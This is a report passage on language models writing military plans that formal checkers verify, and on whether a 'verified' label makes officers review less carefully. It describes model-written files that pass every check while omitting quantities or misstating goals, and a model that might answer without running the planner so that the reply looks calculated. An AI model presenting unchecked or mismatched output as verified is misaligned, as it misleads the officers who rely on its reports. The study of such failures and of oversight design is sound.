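Some of the files that GPT-5 wrote for the model checker passed without fully reflecting the plan. The problem seems to be worse for timings and quantities, which matter a lot in military planning. When Rosa and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on PDDL 2.1 problems, 98% of its files passed every check but only 7% matched the reference's structure. A mismatch doesn't prove an error, since two files can describe the same problem differently. But the known faults included missing quantities and a missing or wrong optimisation target. If the commander wants speed but the file sets fuel as the quantity to minimise, the planner can return a valid plan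 that is too slow.

The checks may miss an enemy who acts outside the model. The opponent in *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) was harder to beat than a scripted one, but it learned only from battles in the same simulator. The paper leaves detecting deception and recognising intent to future work. A plan that scores well may still fail against defenders who keep a missile battery switched off until the bombers have flown past it.

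A plan can be feasible but unwise. In the bridge mission, the 20:00 departure passes every timing rule but leaves 300 soldiers alone for seven hours. Similarly, COA-GPT's score lets enemy losses offset friendly ones, so a plan with heavy friendly losses can still score well. A checker could enforce limits on time alone and on friendly losses, but a commander has to choose those limits.

In LLM+P, nothing checks the model's prose, so the order can differ from the plan, for example by omitting a trip that the planner included. The template script described earlier would prevent this.

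**Questions that never reach the checker.** Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows when to call the planner, and they didn't ask GPT-4 to recognise when a request needs it. If an officer asks a chat tool whether the trucks can make it by 06:00, the model might answer without running the planner, and the reply would look the same as a calculated one. The interface should therefore show which answers came from the planner, using the software's log instead of the model's account.

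Software can reduce omissions, faulty prose and skipped checks through templates, logs and extra rules. False facts and misread goals have to be checked outside the system, for example by phoning the battery or asking the officer to confirm. People still have to judge the enemy and the risk, so it matters how carefully they read a plan that software has already approved.

### Do people read verified plans less carefully?

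Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether language models trust a checking tool too readily, summarises the research on people, who make errors of commission when they follow bad advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the software didn't flag. Omission is the bigger danger with a verified plan, because the remaining errors are the ones the checker didn't flag.

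*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people in aviation, medicine and military settings tended to skip independent verification of automated advice, especially under heavy mental load. A staff planning overnight for a dawn attack is under such a load.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

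The closest evidence on how people respond to the word "verified" comes from a university course in which experts checked AI-written study materials. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. They trusted it because they knew the person who had done the checking. The study warns that such a label can keep reassuring people after the checking has become cursory, for instance because the volume of AI material has grown faster than the time for checking it. Planning tools that write hundreds of options an hour could create the same problem.

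Some evidence is more encouraging. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites five experiments in which people engaged more with an AI system's answer when it was easier to check or the stakes were higher. Military plans have very high stakes, so officers may well read them closely if they are easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research showing that people rely less on AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. The Army's procedure already includes something similar, since the commander does a separate mission analysis before judging the staff's.

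None of these studies gave officers the same faulty plans with and without a "verified" mark, so nobody knows how much the mark affects military planning. It likely has some effect, which probably depends on how the tool presents its results. A bare green tick encourages people to stop reading. A label could instead state what the software tested and what it didn't: "Timings, road and fuel checked at 14:10 against Tuesday's vehicle records. Not checked: bridge strength, enemy numbers, ammunition."

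### Whether the checks are worth it

Supporters can argue that checks permanently remove whole classes of error. A correct fuel critic given correct figures will catch every fuel error, including those a tired officer might miss. Jiang and colleagues note that planners and validators reliably expose undeclared objects and misused conditions. Critics are also easy to add one at a time. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest training the model on the plans that pass, which could raise the share of good drafts and make later acceptances more trustworthy.

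Sceptics can reply that much of the error has moved into the specification, where it does more damage. A wrong missile range in a shared table spoils every plan that uses the missile, whereas a person who misreads the range spoils only one. The checker approves all the faulty plans, and planners who trust it review them less closely than they would an unchecked draft.

A checker removes bad plans, but it also makes the officer who reviews the rest less careful, and the net result depends on the size of each effect. Suppose a model writes 400 bad plans and an officer reviewing them without software catches half, so 200 get through. Now suppose a checker first removes the 300 plans with errors it can detect. The officer, trusting the software, catches only 20% of the remaining 100, so 80 get through. That is far fewer than 200, but an officer who stayed alert would have let through only 50.

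The result reverses if most errors are of the kind that the checker can't see. With these catch rates, the break-even point is

(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.2) = 62.5%

If more than 62.5% of the bad plans contain only invisible errors, the staff would do better without the checker.

That share may rise as models improve. Newer models break fewer formal rules, so misread goals and false facts make up more of their remaining errors. In *OR-License*, mistakes about objectives, preferences and uncertain information already made up about 70% of two recent models' errors. Those errors were on business problems, and the fall from 50% to 20% is a guess, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the same checker can become less useful as the model it checks improves.

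The harm comes from the officer's lower attention, so removing the checker would still be the wrong response. If the officer used the time saved on fuel and timings to check the goal, the facts and the enemy, they might catch 60% of the invisible errors instead of 20%, and 40 bad plans would get through instead of 80.

A staff college could measure the effect directly by giving officers plans with planted errors that no checker would flag, marking half of the plans as verified, and counting how many errors the officers find in each group. If the true catch rates were 50% and 20%, about 40 reviews of faulty plans per group would probably be enough to detect the difference, but a smaller difference would need a larger trial.
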